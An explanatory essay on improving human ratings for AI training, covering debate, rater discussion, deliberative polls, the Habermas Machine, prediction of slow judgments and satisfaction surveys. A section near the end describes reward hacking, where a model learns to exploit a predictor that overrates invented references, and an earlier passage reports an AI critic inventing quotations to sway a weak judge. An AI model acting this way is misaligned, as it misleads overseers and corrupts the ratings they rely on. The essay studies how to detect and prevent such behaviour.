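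An opponent helps less if it overlooks the same things as the other side. If it can cite only four unfavourable studies, the rater ends up at 84%. Two sides can easily share such gaps when they are copies of one model. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, the best ones mostly made the same mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and groups of models that discussed their answers never did better than their strongest member. These models were judging whether an answer was correct, not arguing assigned sides before a judge, but any two debaters that share an error can also leave it unmentioned.

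People and AIs tend to make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and the majority verdict of human raters elsewhere. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the human majority. Giving the human raters search results and quotations raised the combined figure to 91.3%. Although the raters were less accurate than the AI overall, they could add to its accuracy because the researchers gave them the cases where it was weak.

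A well-informed opponent helps little if the judge can't follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues repeated their maths experiment with a judge that could no longer reason at length. The critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics and recovered much of the lost accuracy, though the solver's replies also became more aggressive. A human rater without the relevant training may face the same problem, and a quotation or test result she can understand would help her more than another round of argument.

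### When no fact settles the matter

On evaluative tasks, an opponent can still expose a false statement, but even a rater who has heard every relevant fact may have to decide what she values. Kenton and colleagues warn that on such tasks judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or merely plausible arguments. Raters may also agree only because they all read the same AI's opinion.

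*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who rated a research paper on the basis of one AI-written critique gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the narrower spread, but a developer who saw only the newer ratings might take them for a firm consensus. Asking the AI to check its own critique would not have helped much, because it rated the critique 8 and found nothing wrong with it.

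Length can also make an opinion seem more useful. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), AI judges compared AI-written and human-written critiques of photographs. Cutting the AI critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60 lowered the judges' preference for them by 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the judge. The shorter critiques may have left out useful advice, or the judges may have just liked longer ones. It's hard to say which without asking photographers whether the advice improved their pictures.

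The success of quotations without verdicts suggests that developers could help raters with evaluative tasks by showing them relevant material and leaving the conclusion to them, though these experiments did not test this. For example, a rater judging a poem could see other poems by the same model and might notice a repeated closing image. An AI's opinion that the ending is a cliché would give her less to check. Whoever picks the other poems can still slant her view, so it would be safer to draw them at random.

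## What changes when raters discuss a case before rating it?

Discussion helps raters most when one of them can point to a rule or fact that settles the case. On questions of value, it often brings people's views closer together, but they may agree because they thought harder or because some of them gave in, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Most of the evidence comes from people labelling text, estimating quantities or debating public policy. No one seems to have published a comparison between a model trained on ratings given after discussion and one trained on ordinary ratings.

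### Passing notes between raters

Raters can discuss a case without meeting. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), online workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. This is harder than it sounds, because the official rules count a national politician as having lived in her country but don't count someone who works in a city as having lived there. Workers answered and wrote a justification, then read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer and could then change their own answer.

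Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and those who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time. The second group's first answers were already right 66% of the time, so more than half of the difference appeared before anyone changed an answer in response to an argument. Having to explain their answers may have made workers more careful, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the workers in the two groups differed to begin with.

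Reading an opposing argument could also mislead workers. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as abandoned a wrong answer after reading a good one. When the researchers substituted better-written arguments of their own, workers changed their answers 46% of the time instead of 20%, but the changes were no more likely to be right. This is worrying if a fluent AI ever supplies the arguments.

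Drapeau and colleagues got better results by keeping only workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. With this filter, the full procedure labelled 84% of the sentences correctly, compared with 58% for a majority vote on the same budget. When most workers got a sentence wrong, extra votes only repeated the mistake, but a single good argument could persuade other workers to change their answers. The researchers picked 20 unusually hard sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

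### Talking it through

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the notes with a live chat. Workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules and practise recognising good justifications. The system then paired workers who disagreed, and they argued until they agreed or gave up. On a similar set of sentences, chatting raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and reading notes raised it by 6.8. On word puzzles with up to ten possible answers, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Those puzzles suited discussion well because the researchers had made sure each had one best answer and paid workers a bonus if that was their final answer.

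In a chat, people can respond to their partner's specific mistakes. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts from the sentence task and attributed 79% of the changed answers to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. But each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 for reading a note, largely because workers had to wait for their partners to reply.

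*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people improve just by looking at a case twice. Some workers reconsidered their answers alone, and others reconsidered after seeing who disagreed with them. Neither group improved measurably. Workers who discussed the case in groups of two or three did improve, and they were significantly more accurate than both other groups. This suggests that the discussion itself caused the improvement, though the comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, and the researchers left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have made the result look better than it was.

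### Which disagreements does discussion settle?

Schaekermann and colleagues used the task about where people had lived and a second task, deciding whether a product review was sarcastic. Each group began with one dissenter. Members wrote to each other in two rounds, then privately chose a final answer or called the case irresolvable. They also picked likely reasons for the disagreement from a list, and some of these reasons predicted the outcome.

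| Reason that members gave for disagreeing | What the group tended to do |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on personal taste | Fail to agree |
| The definition is unclear | Fail to agree |
| The text contains evidence for both answers | Fail to agree |
| The text lacks context | Agree on the right answer, if it agreed |
| The case needs more expertise | Agree on the wrong answer, if it agreed |

The last row is the most useful to a developer. A group without the necessary knowledge can become confident in a wrong answer through discussion, and its agreement then hides the mistake. The first three rows are harder to interpret because members gave their reasons after the discussion. Members who had just failed to agree may have concluded from their disagreement that the case was a matter of taste.

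Agreement doesn't show that a question has a correct answer, either. After the researchers allowed for the reasons in the table, groups agreed about sarcasm at least as often as about where someone had lived. The researchers also offered 50 cents for each case on which the whole group gave the expert answer, so members had a financial reason to agree.

Chen and Zhang (2023) propose sorting cases before raters discuss them. Their annotation tool measures separately how ambiguous a case is and how much raters disagree about it. Raters discuss the cases they disagree on and use the results to clarify the guidelines. For ambiguous cases, the developer collects more context instead, which would keep raters from arguing over a sentence that nobody could interpret without the page it came from.

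Even on factual questions, discussion can fail to help. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate between two AIs, answer a question about science or technology, and then discuss the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Unlike the workers in *Cicero*, these participants had no rulebook to cite, and they had already read the arguments for both answers, so they may have had little new to tell each other.

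### Small groups and averages

A developer can get a score by averaging the scores of several discussion groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* with 5,180 people at a live event. Each person first worked alone to answer eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

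The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. A single group answer was no better than the average of five individual ones, so the advantage came from combining discussions. Having a second try made little difference. On the four questions that nobody had discussed, the error of the averaged answers fell by less than 3% between the first try and the second.

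Four groups can beat 1,400 people because averaging removes only some kinds of error. Suppose estimates are off by b on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of s. If n estimates are independent, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + s²/n)

More estimates shrink the second term but don't change b. The next table uses invented figures for a tower 330 metres high. Individual guesses average 400 metres, with a standard deviation of 200. Group estimates, each agreed by five people, average 350 metres, with a standard deviation of 100.

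| People taking part | Typical error, averaging individuals | Typical error, averaging groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 114 m | 102 m |
| 20 | 83 m | 54 m |
| 1,400 | 70 m | 21 m |

Navajas and colleagues found that group answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. For ratings, b corresponds to a bias that raters share, such as a preference for agreeable replies. Discussion might reduce it if someone in the group can explain what is wrong with the agreeable reply.

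Discussion also makes the errors of group members more alike. Navajas and colleagues found that after people talked, their answers varied less within a group and more between groups. When they drew people from different groups instead of taking whole groups, the error of the average fell by another 26%. Five people from one discussion therefore provide less information than five independent raters, and a developer should sample raters from many discussions.

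All this depends on having a true height to compare the answers with. If groups rate how moving a poem is, averaging their scores will give a steadier number, but nobody can check whether b has shrunk.

### Do discussions push groups to extremes?

When people who already lean the same way talk to each other, they tend to lean further that way afterwards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) considers this a serious problem for public deliberation. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, he imagines jurors setting punitive damages against a company whose misconduct has injured a child. Before they talk, the median juror favours $1 million. Sunstein predicts that the jury will tend to award more than that.

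One cause is that when most members favour a high award, most of the arguments the group hears will support one. An assistant that cites only favourable studies can mislead a rater in the same way, without stating anything false. Another cause is that members care what the others think of them. Sunstein quotes an account of groups whose members become reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus.

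A group of raters could be like-minded in this way. In the earlier example of a user's mistaken belief, 55% of raters preferred the reply that agreed with the belief, and training at strength β = 10 produced agreeing replies 65% of the time. Suppose raters now meet in random groups, and everyone in each group adopts the view that most of its members started with.

| How raters decide | Ratings that favour agreement | Agreeing replies after training |
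|---|---|---|
| Alone | 55% | 65% |
| In groups of three | 57% | 84% |
| In groups of five | 59% | 92% |

In this example, the groups' ratings leave out the dissenters' views, and training magnifies the difference, even though nobody becomes more convinced of anything. Recording only the majority verdict of raters who never meet would have the same effect. To make up for this, the discussion would have to change some minds on the merits.

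Researchers who run *deliberative polls* reply that Sunstein's problem comes from how a discussion is set up. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls to find out what the public would think if it could consider an issue properly. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them briefing papers with arguments from several sides. Participants then put questions to experts and discuss the issue in small, mixed groups, where a moderator draws out quieter members and no one has to agree. As an article in Democracy Journal explains, they finish by filling in a detailed survey rather than voting, which shows how their views have changed.

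In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues studied discussion in 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They ask whether discussion brings people nearer to the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, a standard close to reflective judgment. They looked for three distortions: members' views becoming more alike, groups moving towards an extreme, and groups moving towards the views of their socially advantaged members. None was strong or routine. If anything, groups became slightly more moderate.

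This is good evidence that discussion needn't polarise people, although Fishkin is one of the researchers. It doesn't show which safeguard matters most, because the polls use them together. A rater who chats with two colleagues for four minutes has no briefing paper, expert or moderator, so the result may not apply to her. Averages can also hide many changes in individual views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion in deliberation to well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss changes in how people's views are arranged.

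### Majorities and confident speakers

Schaekermann and colleagues also asked whether their groups followed the majority. When a group started out split two to one, it settled on the majority's answer about half the time. They took this as a sign that their procedure had discouraged conformity. But the remaining cases include groups that never agreed as well as groups that the dissenter persuaded, so the majority may still have prevailed in most of the groups that reached agreement.

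In the same experiment, groups in which one person wrote much more than the others were more likely to agree, and more likely to be right when they did. Perhaps that person often knew the rules best. In a follow-up, Navajas and colleagues asked 100 people how their groups had reached their answers. Sharing arguments scored highest, averaging 7.4 to 8.0 out of 10, but following whoever sounded most confident came second, at 6.0 to 6.9.

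Following confident people is reasonable if they tend to be right, and in a study by Carro and colleagues they did. After reading an AI debate, people were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time, the best result of the methods tested, though not clearly better than a simple vote. Weighting private answers this way is probably safer than letting confident people dominate a conversation, where others can hear only how sure they sound. But a model that learns to make raters confidently wrong would benefit either way.

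Replacing some discussants with copies of an AI could make conformity worse. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed them to hold opposing beliefs about the topic. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority copies changed their answers 54% of the time and majority copies 5%, and discussion lowered the panel's accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

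Whether a dissenter should give way depends on what her rating is for. Coyne distinguishes raters who provide evidence about some fact from raters who have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. A developer who wants evidence should welcome a dissenter's change of mind if it comes from seeing a mistake. But when raters represent the public, a dissenter who gives in to keep the peace has in effect lost her vote. In both cases, it makes sense to collect final ratings in private and to keep those of the minority.

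### Letting an AI find the common ground

An AI can also carry on the discussion for people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. In groups of about five, people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. The members rank those drafts and criticize the winner, and the system drafts a new set in response.

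Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and could earn generous bonuses. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two-thirds of the time.

Group members' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a unanimous one scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. An exploratory analysis suggests that a good statement from a human mediator may work just as well.

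Members moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. The AI doesn't seem to have caused this by ignoring dissenters, since its revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than proportional weight. Seeing more statements on the majority's side also didn't make people more likely to move that way.

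Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. They found some evidence that separate groups had moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Groups that never met had apparently found similar reasons persuasive, which is more impressive than agreement within one group. But the groups could also have shared a misconception, because the assembly had no briefing or expert testimony and the system doesn't check facts.

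Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', even though it selects statements by predicted approval, which could reward vague wording. The reward model may also misjudge some members. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. If so, these people would take part in the discussion, but the votes predicted for them in the simulated election would be wrong more often.

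### From conversations to reward models

A rater can also reflect alone, in conversation with an AI. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) used such conversations to build a separate reward model for each person. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully while it picked apples near others' orchards. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then listed features she seemed to be relying on and suggested others, and she explained whether they mattered to her. The conversation also covered an example whose rating the model was uncertain about. The finished reward model was a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt.

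The researchers compared this with a version that had the person's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue. They tested how well each version predicted her labels for new scenarios.

| Study | With reflective dialogue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Dilemmas for a self-driving car (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

The dialogues took 16 to 18 minutes on average. For the driving dilemmas, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels did even better than the reflective version, reaching 79%, so reflection isn't always the best use of their time. The reflective version did better on respect, where people disagreed widely about what the word meant and the same kind of network reached only 59%.

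Part of the benefit may arise because participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. Several said that the AI's suggestions had changed how they thought about respect. Only the version with the dialogue in its prompt had access to those suggestions, so it may have predicted the labels better partly because the suggestions had helped to shape them. Asking people for new labels a week later, or having others suggest different features, would show how much of the change came from the participants themselves.

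Blair and colleagues did not train an agent with these reward models. The Habermas Machine comes closer, because its reward model learned from rankings that people gave during group sessions, but its creators did not compare that model with one trained on rankings from people who worked alone.

To test the effect of discussion directly, a developer could randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs of replies once alone, twice alone, or after a discussion, then train a model on each set of ratings. If the tasks have verifiable answers, the developer could check the models' answers for accuracy. For tasks that depend on judgment, the developer would need new judges who had not taken part in the discussions. Otherwise, an opinion that had spread through the groups would influence both the model's training and its evaluation.

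## How can considered judgments be had at the scale training needs?

Training needs far more ratings than people can give if they think carefully about each one. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons between pairs of replies. At one minute each, these take about 1,667 hours, or about a month's work for ten full-time raters. At one hour each, they take 100,000 hours, or about five years' work for the same ten raters. If the raters were lawyers paid $200 an hour, the bill would rise from about $333,000 to $20 million.

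An hour is a realistic time for judging professional work. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Checking a politician's claim can take even longer. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the research group Ought's account of its project on this problem, mentions five hours for a single judgment.

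The usual answer is to collect a few slow judgments and train a model to predict the rest, as a reward model already does for quick ratings. A few thousand slow judgments may be too few to train a good predictor, but quick ones can partly make up for the shortage because they take little time and often agree with the slow ones. At the rates above, collecting 2,000 slow comparisons and 100,000 quick ones would take about 3,700 hours.

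### Predicting slow answers from quick ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on two tasks with checkable answers, using about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In the first task, people judged claims about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the second, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and could search the web. In both tasks, people answered with a probability from 0 to 1.

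Each person answered each question at three time limits. On the estimation questions, people had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Many people started at 50% and became more confident either way, while those who started out confident seldom changed their minds. A predictor can use this pattern to tell which quick answers are safe to treat as slow ones.

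The researchers then hid most of the slow answers from several prediction methods, to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. They measured each method's error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual slow answers, averaged over the test questions. The table shows the lowest error that any ordinary method achieved.

| Slow answers left in the training data | Error on estimation questions | Error on political claims |
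|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| About 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| About 3% | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

On the estimation questions, the best method kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing with only 3% of the slow answers. But the advantage was small to begin with. The square root of an error of 0.112 is about 0.33, so predictions typically missed by 33 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%.

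A method that predicted people's considered judgments by giving the correct answer with full confidence had an error of 0.216 on the estimation questions, which is worse than guessing. People were often unsure or wrong even after four minutes, so a good predictor of their judgments has to reproduce their doubts and mistakes.

### Why the dataset was unsuitable

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so a method could do fairly well by copying the quick answer. People could also submit early, so some "slow" answers took only 30 seconds. Everyone gave a quick answer first, which may have pulled their later answers towards it, as happened in the experiment with news headlines. The researchers recommended tasks that need more research, in which each extra bit of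 work improves the answer a little.

They also couldn't tell whether people really differed in skill. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, and the best two-thirds may have been equally good. More answers per person would help, as would practice questions and responses richer than a single probability.

The most serious problem for AI training was that each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the methods to learn much from the wording. The two best methods ignored the wording and relied on other people's answers to the same question. A language model in training constantly writes new replies that nobody has judged, so a predictor that relies on existing answers would be useless. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with quick answers, or choosing tasks on which existing language models could already help.

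They also wanted to go beyond questions of fact. A slow judgment of a non-fiction book, for example, depends partly on whether the book taught the reader anything. They had asked researchers how useful they found machine learning papers, but too few volunteers took part.

### What language models can now predict

A language model can apply what it learned in training to a new question. Political claims are a natural test because professional fact-checkers judge them slowly. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to predict PolitiFact's verdicts on a six-level scale. PolitiFact had also supplied the claims for the 2018 study. Without outside help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and web search improved this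 moderately. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when it received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but those summaries included the verdicts, so the model mainly had to find the right verdict.

Newer models do better, at least on an easier version of the task. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored claims for how misleading they were. With a suitable cutoff, its scores correctly classified 91% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, and 66% of those it had rated true or mostly true. A developer who used these scores as a reward would still penalise about a third of the true statements.

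Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, came closer to what Evans and colleagues had wanted to do with research papers. They asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had written based on the scientists' own recent papers. Each scientist judged five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and said whether they would adopt them, which took about 15 minutes on average. Ready-made AI judges predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations never above 0.35, partly because they gave almost everything a middling-to-good score.

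The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' ratings. Training on expert ratings clearly helped. On pairs of hypotheses they had not seen, the biology and social science versions picked the one the scientist preferred 62 to 69% of the time, compared with 49 to 55% for the best ready-made reward model. As a rough comparison, reviewers of conference papers, who were judging something else, agreed with each other on 61% of pairs. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a predictor trained to match their ratings is likely to learn that preference too.

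For *GDPval*, OpenAI trained a grader to imitate its professional experts. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, compared with 71% for two experts, where chance would give 50%. This makes the grader look almost as good as a person, but 71% isn't the ceiling. Suppose each expert gives the typical expert's view with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

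p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.71 gives p ≈ 0.82. A grader that always gave the typical view would match a single expert 82% of the time, so OpenAI's grader had more room to improve than the five-point gap suggests. It was also less reliable on the work of OpenAI's own strongest models, perhaps because it was built on one of them and models tend to rate their own output too highly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

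By November 2026, some AI graders seemed to agree with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of AI coding agents on senior engineers' work, AI graders agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86% of individual criteria, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. However, when the AI graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own. This probably raised all the figures, which come from only five tasks.

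Graders can also agree about which work is better but differ greatly in how harshly they mark. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared AI graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but its marks averaged 41 points lower on a 100-point scale. A constant gap like this does not affect pairwise training, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. It would matter if a developer rejected everything below a fixed mark, but a small set of human marks would be enough to correct it.

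Results are more mixed for evaluative tasks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), language models matched experts well, and better than untrained online workers did, on the aspects of empathy where experts agreed with each other. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), ready-made models rated summaries of public opinion on qualities such as how well they represented a person's view, and the correlation between model and human ratings stayed below 0.4. A developer can't assume that a model that predicts engineers' verdicts will also predict what people think of a summary of their own opinions.

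### Satisfaction surveys on YouTube and Facebook

Video and social media services have been predicting people's stated opinions for years, at a much larger scale. In a 2021 post, YouTube said it had moved from counting clicks to counting the time people spent watching, and then found that people sometimes regretted that time. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few people fill in surveys, a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

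Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos on Facebook. Every day, Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. A small model learns to predict their answers, and Facebook uses its predictions to promote or demote videos. The model correctly identified whether a video matched people's interests 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Facebook's previous rule. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings in user surveys rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%.

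The surveys still collect something close to snap ratings, because people answer right after watching. In *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta team asked people to look ahead and say how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day return better than two other surveys did, including one that asked whether the video was worth people's time. The question is therefore useful to Meta, but people also come back to things they wish they used less.

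*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where seven platforms discussed such surveys. Five of them used surveys about individual posts or videos. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. A predictor this weak can still be useful when there is a lot to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve, the video with the highest predicted score out of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average prediction, and its actual rating will be, on average, 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations above the average rating.

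The wording of the question greatly affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answered "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?". Most people gave a four or five on any five-point scale, and asking whether a post was "worth your time" set such a low bar that it barely separated good posts from very good ones. Still, in a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts by predicted answers to that question reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

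YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone because, it says, some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and similar topics, trained evaluators judge accuracy and the speaker's reputation using published guidelines, with help from doctors and other experts, and a second model extends their judgments to all videos. This system is probably the closest thing in everyday use to a large-scale predictor of considered judgment, though it predicts the judgment of evaluators rather than viewers.

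### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied what would change if a service ranked posts by people's stated wishes. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting what the user would click, share or linger on. Users said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

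Twitter's algorithm selected angrier tweets than the chronological list did (by 0.47 standard deviations), and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological list (by 0.18).

The researchers then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets by each user's own answers and kept the top ten. The new list contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and users saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers.

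The researchers avoided much of this by preferring tweets without political hostility when a user had rated several equally, instead of choosing among them at random. With this small change, hostile tweets became much rarer, and users did not see more tweets from their own side than before.

This was an exploratory analysis of tweets that users had already rated, and nobody used the new ranking as a live feed. With only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote. Still, Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. The headline experiment also suggests this, since partisan bias was as strong in slow answers as in quick ones. A model that predicted considered ratings perfectly would reproduce that bias.

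### When a model trains against the predictor

Facebook and YouTube mostly choose among videos that people have already made. A language model in training can write replies unlike any that the careful raters saw, and its reward depends on the predictor's scores for those replies, not on the raters' own judgments. If the predictor overrates some unusual kind of reply, training will make that kind more common.

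Suppose that 0.5% of a model's replies contain invented references. Careful raters would look up the references and reject these replies. But in the slow-rated sample, replies with references were usually good, so the predictor scores replies with invented references one point higher than the rest. In a test on 1,000 slow-rated replies, this mistake would affect about five and hardly lower the predictor's accuracy. But under the ideal formula for RLHF, training at strength β multiplies the odds of an invented reference by e^β.

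| Training strength β | Replies with invented references | Expected number in 200 fresh replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 7 |
| 5 | 43% | 85 |
| 10 | 99% | 198 |

Answers held back from the original survey would not reveal the problem, because they concern replies from before training.

Researchers have ways to check for this when AI judges supply the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger model from a different developer. If the training judge is just more generous, its scores will be higher by a steady amount. A growing gap suggests that the model is learning to raise that judge's scores in particular. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three strong models as the second judge and counts a criterion as met only if all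 three mark it as met.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit one and how easily it discovers different kinds. A developer could test a predictor of slow ratings the same way before relying on it. A growing gap between two AI judges' scores is good evidence of exploitation, but the second judge may share the first one's blind spots, so a steady gap doesn't rule exploitation out.

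### Fresh slow ratings during training

The developer can address this weakness by pausing training periodically, having raters slowly judge a sample of the model's new replies, and adding those judgments to the predictor's training data. In the example, 200 slow ratings collected before training would include about one reply with invented references, while 200 collected after training at β = 5 would include about 85, enough for the predictor to learn that such replies deserve a low score. If it then scored them one point below the rest, training at the same strength from the original model would almost eliminate them.

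Ten rounds of 200 one-hour ratings would take 2,000 hours, or 2% of the time needed to rate all 100,000 comparisons slowly. But small samples limit which changes the developer can detect. If careful raters approved of 60% of replies in one round and 50% in the next, the developer could only just distinguish the drop from chance with 200 ratings per round. Detecting a drop of five points would take about 800 ratings per round.

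Choosing which replies to send to the raters is harder. Ought argues that a predictor should detect unfamiliar cases and flag them for human guidance, which would direct slow ratings to where they are most needed. Cunningham and colleagues report that predictors worked better on some kinds of content than others, and that platforms might need extra surveys on the kinds that are predicted less well. However, a predictor can be confident and wrong, as with the invented references, and would not flag those cases. The developer should therefore also send some replies chosen at random and some of those with the highest predicted scores.

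Random samples can also correct the predictor's overall estimate. Suppose it predicts that careful raters would approve of 80% of a model's replies, both overall and in a random sample. If they approve of only 65% of the sample, the developer can lower the overall estimate by 15 points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for working out how many human ratings an estimate needs when it combines them with AI ratings. The paper accepts AI ratings alone for low-stakes, well-defined questions, but keeps experts as the standard for matters such as safety and mental health.

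Meta's daily surveys are the closest public example of this kind of updating, but they collect quick opinions. With slow ratings, training would have to pause or continue without up-to-date ratings while experts spend an hour on each reply. Updating also corrects only the faults that the experts notice, so a model could still learn to exploit weaknesses they share with the predictor.

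## Does each rater have one reflective judgment to approximate?

Extra time, information and discussion can bring a rating closer to a rater's reflective judgment only if she has one. People mostly seem to hold a settled view on clear cases, but many answer the same question about a close case differently a few days later. Careful thought might also lead the same person to more than one conclusion about such a case.

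### Ratings made up on the spot

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than looking up one they already have. One piece of evidence is *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has secretly replaced the thing they chose. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

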